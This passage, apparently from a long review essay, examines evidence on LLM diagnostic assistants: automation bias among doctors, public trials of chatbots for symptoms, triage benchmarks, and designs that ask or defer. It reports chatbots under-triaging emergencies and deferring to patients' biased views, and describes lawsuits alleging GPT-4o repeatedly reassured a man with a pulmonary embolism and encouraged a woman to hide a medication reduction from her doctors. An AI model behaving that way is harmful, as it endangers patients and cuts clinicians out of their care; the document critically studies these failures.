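The adherence figures are also weak because nobody measured how often radiologists would have made the same mistakes unaided. If an assistant puts muscle strain first for the 48-year-old with chest pain and the doctor diagnoses muscle strain, the doctor may have followed the assistant, or the story about the suitcase may have misled them both independently.

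*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this coincidence. In spring 2025, 13 family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations with patients simulated by GPT-4o. A separate assistant, built on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, listened to every conversation and kept revising a differential with brief reasons. In 140 randomly chosen consultations, the doctor could see the differential, along with suggested questions and examinations. In the other 120, the assistant ran in the background and the doctor saw none of its output.

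The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 51 of the consultations where doctors could see it, and in 29 of those (56.9 percent) the doctors put the same wrong diagnosis first. It was also wrong in 47 of the consultations where doctors could not see it, and in 19 of those (40.4 percent) they gave the same wrong diagnosis. Without the second group for comparison, doctors would have appeared to follow bad advice 57 percent of the time, although much of that agreement would have happened anyway. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, seeing the suggestion raised agreement with it by 17 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 36.8, so the true effect could be nothing or could be large.

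One cannot subtract 40 percent from the radiologists' figures, because the tasks were so different. Radiologists who saw a single answer gave the model's wrong diagnosis only 25 to 31 percent of the time, so their unaided rate on those cases was probably lower than 40 percent. The unaided rate may have been higher on the cases where the list was wrong. If so, part of the 63 and 80 percent reflects wrong diagnoses that radiologists would have made without a list.

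The Madrid results also provide firmer evidence that the assistant helped doctors include the right disease than that it helped them choose it. Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them in an adjusted 74.6 percent of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62.3 percent without it. For the diagnosis they put first, the figures were 57.0 and 47.8 percent, a difference that may be due to chance. This pattern is roughly consistent with the defence of lists as memory aids.

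The assistant helped most in difficult cases, raising accuracy by 43.9 points in the hardest quarter but lowering it by 7.7 points in the easiest. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because Cusacovich and colleagues graded difficulty by how the unassisted doctors did on the same cases. A case those doctors got wrong by chance would count as hard and would then seem to improve with the assistant. The doctors could not look anything up with or without the assistant, so the gain over ordinary practice is probably smaller. The assistant is a commercial product of Medsys AI, where one of the three researchers works.

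### Errors planted in the advice

A model that is usually right makes too few mistakes to study. In *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol of a trial in Pakistan, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) therefore planted errors in the advice. The errors were subtle but clinically significant, and were designed so that a trained doctor could spot them.

Forty-four physicians took part between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can and cannot do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional sources. The recommendations were error-free for 22 physicians, while the other 22 were given six recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in then graded the answers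 for the differential, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians scored an average of 84.9 percent with error-free advice and 73.3 percent with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases with error-free advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

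These averages cover all six vignettes, but ChatGPT's advice contained errors in only three. If those errors did not affect scores on the other three, the drop on the affected vignettes was about twice as large, or 28 points on the graded score and 37 on the first-choice diagnosis. The drop must have been larger still among physicians who read the flawed advice, because only about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician.

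The course in AI evidently didn't make these physicians immune. No untrained doctors took part, so it is unknown whether the course made them less vulnerable. The same team has since tested a nudge against the problem with a newer model.

The title attributes the loss to automation bias, but the trial can't show whether flawed advice misled physicians or only failed to help them. Every physician had ChatGPT, so the trial compared good advice with flawed advice. If physicians would have scored 73 percent without an assistant, good advice raised their score by 12 points and flawed advice left it unchanged. If they would have scored 80 percent, flawed advice lowered it by about 7 points. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated these possibilities.

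Research on other kinds of AI advice suggests that bad advice misleads clinicians. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy significantly below baseline. So the physicians in Pakistan may well have done worse than they would have alone, though nobody can say by how much.

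The effect can be much larger. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which established its credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The review warns against applying these figures to clinical practice, partly because the experiment used no real AI system.

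The mammogram suggestion was a single rating, and it misled even experts about half the time. In Spitzer and colleagues' trial, a single answer was among the formats that misled radiologists least, so format alone evidently doesn't determine how often clinicians are misled. The run of correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram study may have mattered more. The task may have too, because a reader torn between two neighbouring ratings has little reason to resist a suggestion that favours one of them.

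Explanations are not a dependable protection either. The review of medical education concludes that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of research at Columbia University, reports that people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. The researchers had not expected to see this so clearly in experienced clinicians, and physicians deferred particularly strongly when they saw LLM explanations first. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that step-by-step reasoning mainly helps doctors catch mistakes. Whether explanations make doctors more accurate probably depends on the quality of the model, since a persuasive argument improves accuracy as long as its conclusion is usually right.

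### Specialists' notes in two Chinese hospitals

These experiments all used written, recorded or simulated patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,069 real patients and 111 specialists from 24 disciplines, which ran in two hospitals in western China from February to April 2025. The chatbot, PreA, ran on a model the paper calls GPT-4.0 mini.

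In two of the three groups, patients talked to PreA on a phone for about three and a half minutes, alone or with help from staff, before seeing the specialist. PreA then wrote a report with the history, suggested tests, a treatment recommendation and one to three possible diagnoses, each with evidence for and against. This report is much closer to a reasoned conclusion than the five-item list for the 48-year-old. The specialist read it just before the patient came in. In the third group, the specialist received only the patient's age and sex.

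Consultations were 28.7 percent shorter when the patient had used PreA alone (3.14 minutes compared with 4.41). Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named the preliminary diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features.

Tao and colleagues worried that specialists might simply adopt the report, so they looked for traces of it in the clinical notes. They took 576 notes on patients who had used PreA and 300 on patients who had not, and trained a classifier on two-thirds of them to tell the two groups apart. It did no better than chance on the remaining notes. Separate comparisons of the history, examination, diagnoses, tests and treatments also found no significant differences. The researchers call this compelling evidence that specialists did not directly adopt LLM content.

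"Compelling" seems too strong. The result is good evidence that specialists did not paste PreA's sentences into their notes, but the researchers had made that difficult by showing the report on the patient's phone, where nobody could copy it across. The result would not reveal whether a specialist had read "pneumonia" on the phone and typed it into the record, because the note would look ordinary. The separate analysis of diagnoses would have missed this too, because it compared only how many diagnoses the specialists recorded. If a specialist wrote "muscle strain" where an unassisted colleague would have written "pulmonary embolism", the count would be one in both cases.

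The researchers also compared PreA's reports with the specialists' notes on the same patients. The diagnoses agreed in 66.7 percent of cases and conflicted in fewer than 6 percent, and the remaining notes recorded no diagnosis. When specialists recorded a diagnosis, it therefore agreed with the report more than 90 percent of the time. PreA and the specialists may have reached the same correct diagnosis separately, or the specialists may have followed the report. Hidden suggestions like those in the Madrid study would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the Chinese patients in the comparison group never talked to PreA, so there were no reports to compare with their notes.

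The trial also did not establish which diagnoses were right. It planted no errors and did not follow the patients to a confirmed diagnosis, so it can't show how specialists respond when PreA is wrong. If specialists had adopted a few wrong diagnoses from PreA's reports, the errors would have gone unnoticed among the 576 notes.

### Why a laboratory and a clinic might differ

The Pakistani trial found that bad advice lowered accuracy, while the Chinese trial found no trace of the advice in doctors' notes. Both results can be true, and they probably seem to conflict mainly because the trials measured different things. The Pakistani trial marked answers against a known diagnosis, while the Chinese trial looked for similarities between the notes and the advice. The settings also differed, and not all of those differences favour the clinic.

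Errors are much rarer in ordinary use than in experiments designed to study them, such as the one in Pakistan, where half of the recommendations for one group were wrong. If 5 percent of an assistant's reports in a clinic were wrong, and each wrong report lowered a doctor's chance of a correct first diagnosis by 37 points, as the Pakistani figures suggest, average accuracy would fall by less than 2 points. A trial could easily miss that. A hospital that sees 1,000 patients a day would still make about 18 additional wrong diagnoses daily, though good reports would prevent some others. Doctors may also be less alert to errors when errors are rare. The mammogram readers had seen ten correct suggestions in a row before the first wrong one, and a specialist who uses a good assistant might see 50.

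A specialist also sees the patient, unlike the reader of a vignette, and so has more ways to check automated advice. People defer more to such advice when it is harder to check, according to the review of medical education. This may also help explain why Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists, who had the scan in front of them, resisted single answers fairly well. But a three-minute consultation leaves little time for checking, and specialists in the PreA trial saw about 15 percent more patients per shift than comparable colleagues who did not take part.

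The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each PreA report. That is enough time to read one to three diagnoses, but hardly enough to weigh the evidence for and against each, along with the history and suggested tests. Some specialists may therefore have used a well-reasoned report as if it were a bare list. The short reading time could also have limited the report's influence, although the specialists saw it before they met the patient, the order that produced more deference in the Columbia research.

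Responsibility also differs between the study and practice. A radiologist who gets an online case wrong harms nobody, and Spitzer and colleagues paid no bonus for accuracy. A specialist with a real patient has strong reasons to be careful, and perhaps also a reason to follow a written recommendation, since rejecting it could later look like ignoring a warning.

A trial could settle much of this without deliberately introducing errors into patients' care. All patients would talk to the assistant, but only half of the specialists would see its report. Once diagnoses were confirmed, the researchers would identify the wrong reports and compare how often specialists made the same mistakes with and without seeing them. The trial would have to be large. If 5 percent of reports were wrong, 8,000 patients would yield only 400 wrong reports, and specialists would see only half of those.

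## What patients do with a list of possible conditions

A patient who reads a list of possible conditions at home lacks most of what a clinician would use to rank them. A specialist, by contrast, sees the patient in person, even after spending only 15 seconds on an assistant's report.

A clinician knows how common each condition is among people with similar complaints. An emergency doctor has seen hundreds of patients with chest pain and knows roughly how few of them had a clot in the lung, while a patient may know only of a neighbour who died of one. A clinician can also examine and test. The 25-year-old with chest pain could press on the sore spot at home, but only if someone explained that it mattered, and few people can measure their own troponin. A clinician also knows which conditions are urgent. Most people would recognise "heart attack" as an emergency, but "pulmonary embolism" may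 mean nothing to them.

*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' triage advice (where and how soon to seek care), cites a 2026 poll by the health policy organisation KFF. In the poll, 32 percent of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of those, 41 percent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

### The same list at home

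Suppose the 48-year-old and the 25-year-old both read the five-item list (muscle strain, pneumonia, pulmonary embolism, heart attack, panic attack) on a Friday evening. The 48-year-old remembers lifting a suitcase, sees muscle strain at the top, takes ibuprofen and goes to bed. No item on the list was wrong, but the list falsely reassured the 48-year-old, whose illustrative probability of a clot is still 20 percent.

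Needless alarm harms patients even when nothing is wrong. The 25-year-old notices "heart attack" on the list and spends the night in an emergency department. If given the D-dimer test from the earlier example, this patient has about an even chance of a positive result, which may lead to a CT scan, although the probability of a clot was only 3 percent.

The 48-year-old might also not settle on any of the listed conditions. With five possibilities, it can seem reasonable to wait and see which one it is, so the patient decides to ring a doctor on Monday. A better ranking might have prevented the false reassurance, but an undecided patient also needs to be told what to do next and by when.

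### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured what people do with a chatbot's suggestions. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about illness in everyday life, one of them based on a pulmonary embolism. Three doctors revised each scenario until they agreed which of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, was right. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions to consider in each scenario.

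Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults worked through one or two scenarios each, as if the symptoms were their own. The researchers randomly assigned them to chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants chose a level of care and named every condition they considered relevant to that choice. Their list of conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

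| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

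The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47 percent of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name one of the dangerous conditions that the doctors had marked as "red flags".

The chatbots made no clear difference to whether people chose the right level of care, which matters more for safety. About 43 percent of all answers were right, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the scenario was. The trial shows that the models gave users no measurable advantage, even though they could identify the likely conditions almost perfectly. It doesn't show that chatbots led people to the wrong level of care more often than a search engine would have.

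### Where the chain broke

Averaged over the three models in the table, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell by about 26 points when the models got the facts from a participant instead of the full scenario. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's own answer.

To find the causes, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out necessary facts. In seven of these, participants added symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. In the other nine, they added nothing, although they had the whole scenario in writing. Some participants asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the range of likely responses.

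The models also misinterpreted information they did receive. In two cases, they gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more detail. In two others, they focused on a single term that was not central to the scenario, in one case "Saudi Arabia". In the most worrying example, two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words, but one reply correctly recommended emergency care and the other recommended lying down in a dark room.

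The second loss bears most directly on lists. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 percent of these were relevant. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7 percent were relevant. Picking at random from the model's suggestions would have scored about 34 percent, so the participants' own judgement added very little. They evidently had trouble choosing even from a list of two or three conditions.

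Bean and colleagues did not compare formats, so their study does not prove that a reasoned conclusion would have fixed the problem. Many of the replies probably already contained some reasons and advice. Patients may also struggle to tell a good explanation from a bad one. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, five physicians found clear differences in accuracy and urgency between answers from three chatbots, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. For ChatGPT, the answers that physicians judged more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. The group was tiny and mostly young, but the results suggest caution about simply adding more reasoning to replies for patients.

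### When the patient has already chosen a diagnosis

A patient who has picked a condition from a list may state it as fact in the next conversation. The 48-year-old might write on Saturday, "I pulled a muscle lifting my suitcase and now it hurts to breathe. What helps?" The patient might not mention the flight because it no longer seems relevant.

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) simulated an extreme version of this in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*. They had GPT-4o mini play the patient in 1,273 multiple-choice cases in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The patient described the case fairly in the ordinary version, but in the biased version believed one of the wrong answers, stressed whatever supported it and played down the rest, without leaving out the contrary facts. After three rounds of conversation, the model under test chose a diagnosis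 or other answer from four options. In a further version, another model, o1-mini, read the conversation and made the final choice.

| Accuracy | Ordinary patient | Biased patient | Biased patient, o1-mini chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 67.3% |
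| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 72.8% |

Accuracy fell in all six models, by between 7 and 39 points, and GPT-3.5 Turbo dropped to the level of guessing. The wrong answer was the one the patient favoured in 46.7 percent of Gemini 1.5 Pro's errors and 81.0 percent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Zuo and colleagues compare these figures with the one-third expected by chance. That baseline is probably too low, because they had given the patient the most plausible wrong answer, which would attract more than a third of errors anyway. The patient's preference still seems to have influenced the weaker models.

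Telling the models to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy with biased patients by only 2.5 to 5.5 points. Telling them to watch for bias, or to separate facts from opinions step by step, helped some models and hurt others.

Handing the conversation to o1-mini recovered much more, except with GPT-4o. But o1-mini scored 85.1 percent with biased patients when it conducted the whole interview itself, 10 to 21 points more than when it read another model's conversation. This suggests that a model that is good at diagnosis can't fully make up for a poor interview.

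The size of the effect should not be generalized to real patients. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated patient had an unusually strong and steady bias and used medical terms such as "bulging disc". The trial by Bean and colleagues gives another reason for caution about simulated patients in general. When GPT-4o played the participants, it named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than the human participants did, and its results in each scenario did not predict theirs.

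### Where consumer chatbots send people

Bean and colleagues used models from 2024. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT's health feature within weeks of its announcement in January 2026. The researchers gave the feature 60 vignettes, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's sex and whether a relative had played down the symptoms. The feature had to choose one of four levels of care, from monitoring at home to going to an emergency department immediately.

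The publicized result was that the system recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, instead of going to an emergency department, in 52 percent of emergencies. That figure represents 33 of 64 replies, all based on only four vignettes about two conditions. Of the 33 errors, 28 involved a severe asthma attack and the rest involved diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. In 128 other replies about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the system never recommended less urgent care than was needed. It therefore seems to have handled textbook emergencies well but failed when the danger lay in how the illness was developing.

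Needless alarm was more common but milder. In cases that needed no doctor, 65 percent of replies recommended seeing one, though none recommended an emergency department. The share was 95 percent when the patient gave only symptoms, as patients at home usually do, and 34 percent when the vignette included vital signs or test results.

A relative's reassurance also affected replies in borderline cases, where the share that moved to a different level of care rose from 3.3 to 13.3 percent. Ramaswamy and colleagues say most of the shifts were towards less urgent care, but the majority was narrow, at 21 of 40 across all borderline cases.

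Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) dispute the emergency figure in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. The original prompt forbade clarifying questions and required a single letter as the answer, which is not how people use a chatbot. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro one asthma case 25 times in each of two formats. It never recommended emergency care when it had to choose a letter and always did when it could write freely. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times out of 25 when it had to choose a letter and all 25 times when it could write freely.

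Their second experiment, which used the original vignettes, complicates this. On the four emergency vignettes, six models recommended too little urgency in 17 percent of replies to the original prompt and 50 percent of free-text replies. In each of those free-text failures, the model advised the patient to be seen the same day, which the scoring counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". In 60 percent of the free-text replies, the advice to go to an emergency department depended on something the patient had to check or report.

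Fraile Navarro and colleagues are right that a test limited to one message can't score conditional advice fairly, and the 52 percent should not be read as a general rate of missed emergencies. But they did not test ChatGPT Health itself. Conditional advice also works only if the patient checks whether it applies, and in Bean's transcripts many people never supplied the missing facts. An appointment later that day may also be too late for someone having a severe asthma attack.

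### Advice before questions

The order of a reply also matters because a patient may stop reading before the end. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, sent ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Instant) a terse message about vomiting and possible food poisoning in July 2026. The reply named food poisoning, a stomach virus, medication side effects, alcohol and migraine, then advised sips of fluid and bland food, listed reasons to seek urgent care, and asked four questions. Only the third question could have revealed that the imagined patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin dose. The urgent-care list mentioned underlying medical conditions, but a patient who felt ill and had already found the diet advice might not have read that far. *CARE-Bench* describes the same fault as a mixture of signals for action, in which self-care, emergency warnings and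 follow-up questions compete in one long answer.

Hua and colleagues then ran four scripted cases on three models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 9 of the 12 combinations, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Adding a short instruction to ask first reduced this to zero. In one script, which resembles the invented case, a patient with a sore calf after a long ride suspects a pulled muscle. All three models suggested treatment for a strain before asking about clot risk. They did better on the chest-pain script, where all three opened with emergency warnings and questions. The word "chest" may prompt more caution than "leg". Each combination was run only once, so the counts illustrate a pattern but can't be used to estimate how common it is.

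### Lawsuits and what they establish

Several families and patients have accused ChatGPT of causing serious harm, and one accusation closely resembles the invented case. According to Reuters' *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition* (2026), Scott Winters of Florida claims in a lawsuit that GPT-4o advised him to stay home and limit his movement when he had dizzy spells, and later described tenderness in his groin as probably not dangerous. He entered hospital the next day with a pulmonary embolism. According to the lawsuit, doctors attributed it to his lack of movement.

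CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* adds that Winters accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that blaming a chatbot for the whole outcome oversimplifies people's medical decisions. So far, the claims about ChatGPT's advice and its part in the embolism come from Winters.

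A second case has somewhat more outside evidence. Bowen Wan, a software engineer in Seattle with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after reducing her medication. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up the reduction schedule and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. Business Standard's *Chinese parents sue OpenAI over daughter's death linked to ChatGPT advice* reports that the *New York Times* reviewed more than 270,000 messages between her and the chatbot, so her parents are not the only source for the conversations. According to the complaint, the medical examiner gave the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy and found a low level of the drug in her blood. IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* notes that these findings do not establish that ChatGPT caused her death. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said newer models are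 better at recognising urgent situations.

Both lawsuits allege that the chatbot kept repeating a reassuring conclusion, not that it gave a bare list. This is closer to premature closure and to the agreement with patients that Zuo and colleagues simulated. According to both complaints, the chatbot at first recommended medical advice or supervision but later stopped doing so or worked around it. Tests that last one message or three rounds would miss such a change.

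### Newer models and real patients

Defenders of consumer chatbots can reply that all this evidence is old or artificial, since GPT-4o is no longer available and people with real symptoms have more reason to be careful than volunteers paid £2.25. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound, but they doubt that better models will necessarily help real users.

Newer models seem to give better advice when they have the facts. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, July 2026) tested three chatbots on 150 respiratory questions through their public websites. Of the 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency for four, Gemini 3.5 Flash for eight and Grok 4.1 for 11. These rates are much lower than the 52 percent for ChatGPT Health, although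 the questions and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison. When the researchers repeated each question about ten days later, the answer's clinical content was consistent for 94 percent of questions with ChatGPT and 85 percent with Grok. Some patients would still get different advice for the same symptoms, as in Bean's haemorrhage example.

Progress may be slower in mental health. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT recommended too little urgency in 10 percent of replies, Gemini in 16 percent, and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in 22 percent. The best of them gave a complete response to only 12 of 30 crises.

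None of these tests involved a person trying to use the answer. On their own, the models in Bean's trial named a relevant condition about 95 percent of the time, so more medical knowledge could have raised that figure only slightly. The losses came from what people typed and what they understood from the answers. Newer models will reduce those losses only if they are better at interviewing people and explaining their answers. The 2026 models that Hua and colleagues tested still tended to give advice first unless instructed otherwise.

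Tao and colleagues' hospital trial offers some evidence that real patients can convey useful facts to an assistant that asks for them. The reports from its chatbot, PreA, mostly agreed with the specialists' diagnoses. But the specialists had read the reports before making their diagnoses, and the patients were already in a hospital waiting to see a doctor. Someone alone at home may be frightened or in pain, and has no written scenario to copy from.

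Experience with other automated triage is moderately encouraging. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review that covers more than LLM chatbots, found that tools underestimated urgency at rates between 2 and 17.2 percent. No study reported a serious adverse event attributable to the tool, but the samples were too small to rule out rare harm. If none of 877 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 300.

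Good advice also has to be given in a form that patients act on. In one study in the review, conducted during the COVID-19 pandemic, 53 percent of patients the tool classified as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours.

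## Assistants that ask, defer or argue for and against

An assistant with too little information for a diagnosis can ask a question or pass the case to a clinician (which researchers call deferral) instead of replying with a list. Other designs keep the list but add an estimated probability that it contains the right diagnosis, or the evidence for and against each condition.

### Deciding, asking and deferring

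Suppose the 48-year-old types only "chest pain and breathlessness since this morning." The assistant could name a diagnosis, ask about recent travel, or send the patient to a doctor. Asking makes sense if the patient can supply a fact that would change the advice, but if only a scan can settle the diagnosis, more questions just delay the scan. A system that can only answer or abstain doesn't tell the patient which case applies, so "I can't say" leaves them unsure whether to type more or go to the hospital.

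*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026), a benchmark from October, tested how three models choose between deciding, asking and deferring. It used 50 invented patients from the DDXPlus dataset, with 49 different diseases among them, and showed each model 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of each patient's recorded facts, which made 200 situations. The models saw a list of candidate diseases but not how much of the record was hidden, so they had to judge from the clinical facts whether they knew enough. A model that chose to ask picked one question from a list of those whose answers were still hidden, received the answer from the record, and then had to decide or defer.

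| First action | Decided | Asked | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.0% | 33.5% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 53.5% | 21.0% | 25.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.5% | 65.0% | 16.5% |

At least two of the models disagreed in 137 of the 200 situations. Even with the complete record, Qwen asked for more information in half of the cases, compared with 6 percent for Gemini and 2 percent for GPT. Some of this difference may come from the settings, since Yang and Wu ran GPT with its reasoning turned off and left the others at their defaults. The dataset doesn't specify which action was right, so the figures can't show whether the models' choices were safe. Still, a patient's chance of a referral evidently depends a great deal on the model.

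Yang and Wu also checked whether Qwen asked useful questions. For each of its 105 answerable questions, they compared the fact it chose with a hidden fact picked at random. Qwen gave a diagnosis 67.6 percent of the time after the fact it chose and 57.1 percent after the random one, a borderline difference. The diagnoses it gave were correct about equally often (64.8 and 66.7 percent). The chosen facts may therefore have made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis without making it more accurate.

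In a further comparison, Qwen worked through the same 200 situations with only two options, deciding or abstaining.

| Qwen's final result | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| Abstained or deferred | 63 | 67 |
| Asked when no facts were left | Not possible | 25 |

The extra options reduced correct diagnoses by 27 and wrong ones by only two. They prevented 14 of the original 32 mistakes, but at least 12 of the 30 mistakes made with them were new. With the complete record, wrong diagnoses fell from nine to two, but in 25 of those 50 situations Qwen asked for another fact when none was left, so the patient would have received neither a diagnosis nor a referral.

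A real assistant can ask more than one question, which might improve these results, but it also has to come up with its own questions instead of choosing from a menu, which is harder. The 2026 chatbots that Hua and colleagues tested needed only a short instruction to ask questions before advising, but asking good questions is more difficult. Yang and Wu cite MediQ, a 2024 benchmark in which prompting models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse.

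Training may work better than prompting. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system trained to request information and revise its hypotheses before committing to a diagnosis. It diagnosed a set of hospital cases more accurately than existing systems and used fewer tests. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) presents ACTMED, which uses Bayesian reasoning to choose the next test. Experts judged its choices and its updates to the estimated risk reasonable in 94.5 percent of cases. These results suggest that the weakness in Qwen's questions is avoidable, although a reasonable test can still lead to a wrong diagnosis.

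An assistant that asks questions or defers to a clinician gives the patient a next step, which a bare list does not. Questions take time, and some patients will give up before the last one. Deferral takes up appointments and clinicians' time. At GPT's rate, an assistant would immediately refer about 255 of every 1,000 patients for review. A referral also has to include how soon the patient should go.

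### Blocking a conclusion when facts are missing

An assistant that decides when to ask for more information has to detect that something is missing. *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (2026) points out that clinicians diagnose when the critical findings are present and otherwise gather more evidence, whereas a trained model will produce a diagnosis for any patient. Developers can add a fixed rule, separate from the model, that lists the facts a conclusion requires. If the record lacks one, the software withholds or flags the conclusion, however confident the model is.

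*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026), an August preprint on verifying LLM output, describes a small example in which a DeepSeek chat model diagnosed 20 fictional cases, 10 from textbooks and 10 harder ones. The model got all the textbook cases right and gave acceptable answers to eight of the harder ones. In both failures, it made a confident diagnosis without enough evidence, for example at a confidence of 0.7 with no laboratory results. A handwritten rule that checked whether the needed information was present flagged both failures, as well as a third case that a human reviewer had passed as correct.

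Three failures are far too few to show how well such a rule works, and nobody independently confirmed the third. Yin reports no false alarms, but only after calibrating the rule.

Yin then replaced the handwritten rule with the Alvarado score, which doctors use for suspected appendicitis and which adds up points for eight findings. When some findings are missing, Yin's software calculates the lowest and highest scores the patient could have. The new rule blocks a definite diagnosis only if the missing findings could change the result. One patient's score could have been anything from 3 to 8, so the rule blocked a definite diagnosis. Another patient was missing a blood count, but the score had to be between 7 and 9. Even 7 means high risk, so the rule did not block the diagnosis.

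Yin suggests extending the method to chest pain with the Wells score, a checklist for pulmonary embolism. The score gives 3 points if a clot is the leading diagnosis, 1.5 for a pulse above 100, 1.5 for recent surgery or several days in bed, and 1 for cancer. The 48-year-old has none of the remaining items, which are leg swelling, an earlier clot and coughing up blood. A total above 4 makes a clot "likely."

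The 48-year-old has not mentioned their pulse, surgery, bed rest or cancer, so the score could be anywhere from 3 to 7. The assistant should not classify the risk yet, but it can ask the patient to count their pulse. If the pulse is above 100, the score is at least 4.5 and will stay above the threshold whatever the other answers are.

The example also shows a weakness in the check, because the first 3 points depend on someone's judgement that a clot is the leading diagnosis. If the LLM makes that judgement, it influences the check that is supposed to limit it. Yin found similar failures in other experiments, where a model wrote the condition that the software then used to check the model's work.

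A completeness check can also show that the facts are complete, but not that the list of diseases is. As Yin argues, software can test a proposed answer against a rule, but in open-ended diagnosis it cannot prove that nothing was left out. The 48-year-old could supply every item of the Wells score without anyone considering aortic dissection.

The check records what nobody has examined yet and provides a next step, but it also leads to more questions and tests. A rule requiring laboratory results would block every diagnosis for patients at home and send them all to a clinic. It could also do harm in an emergency, so it should withhold only the diagnosis, never the advice to get help immediately. Yin did not measure how much time false alarms would waste.

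### Lists with a stated chance of containing the diagnosis

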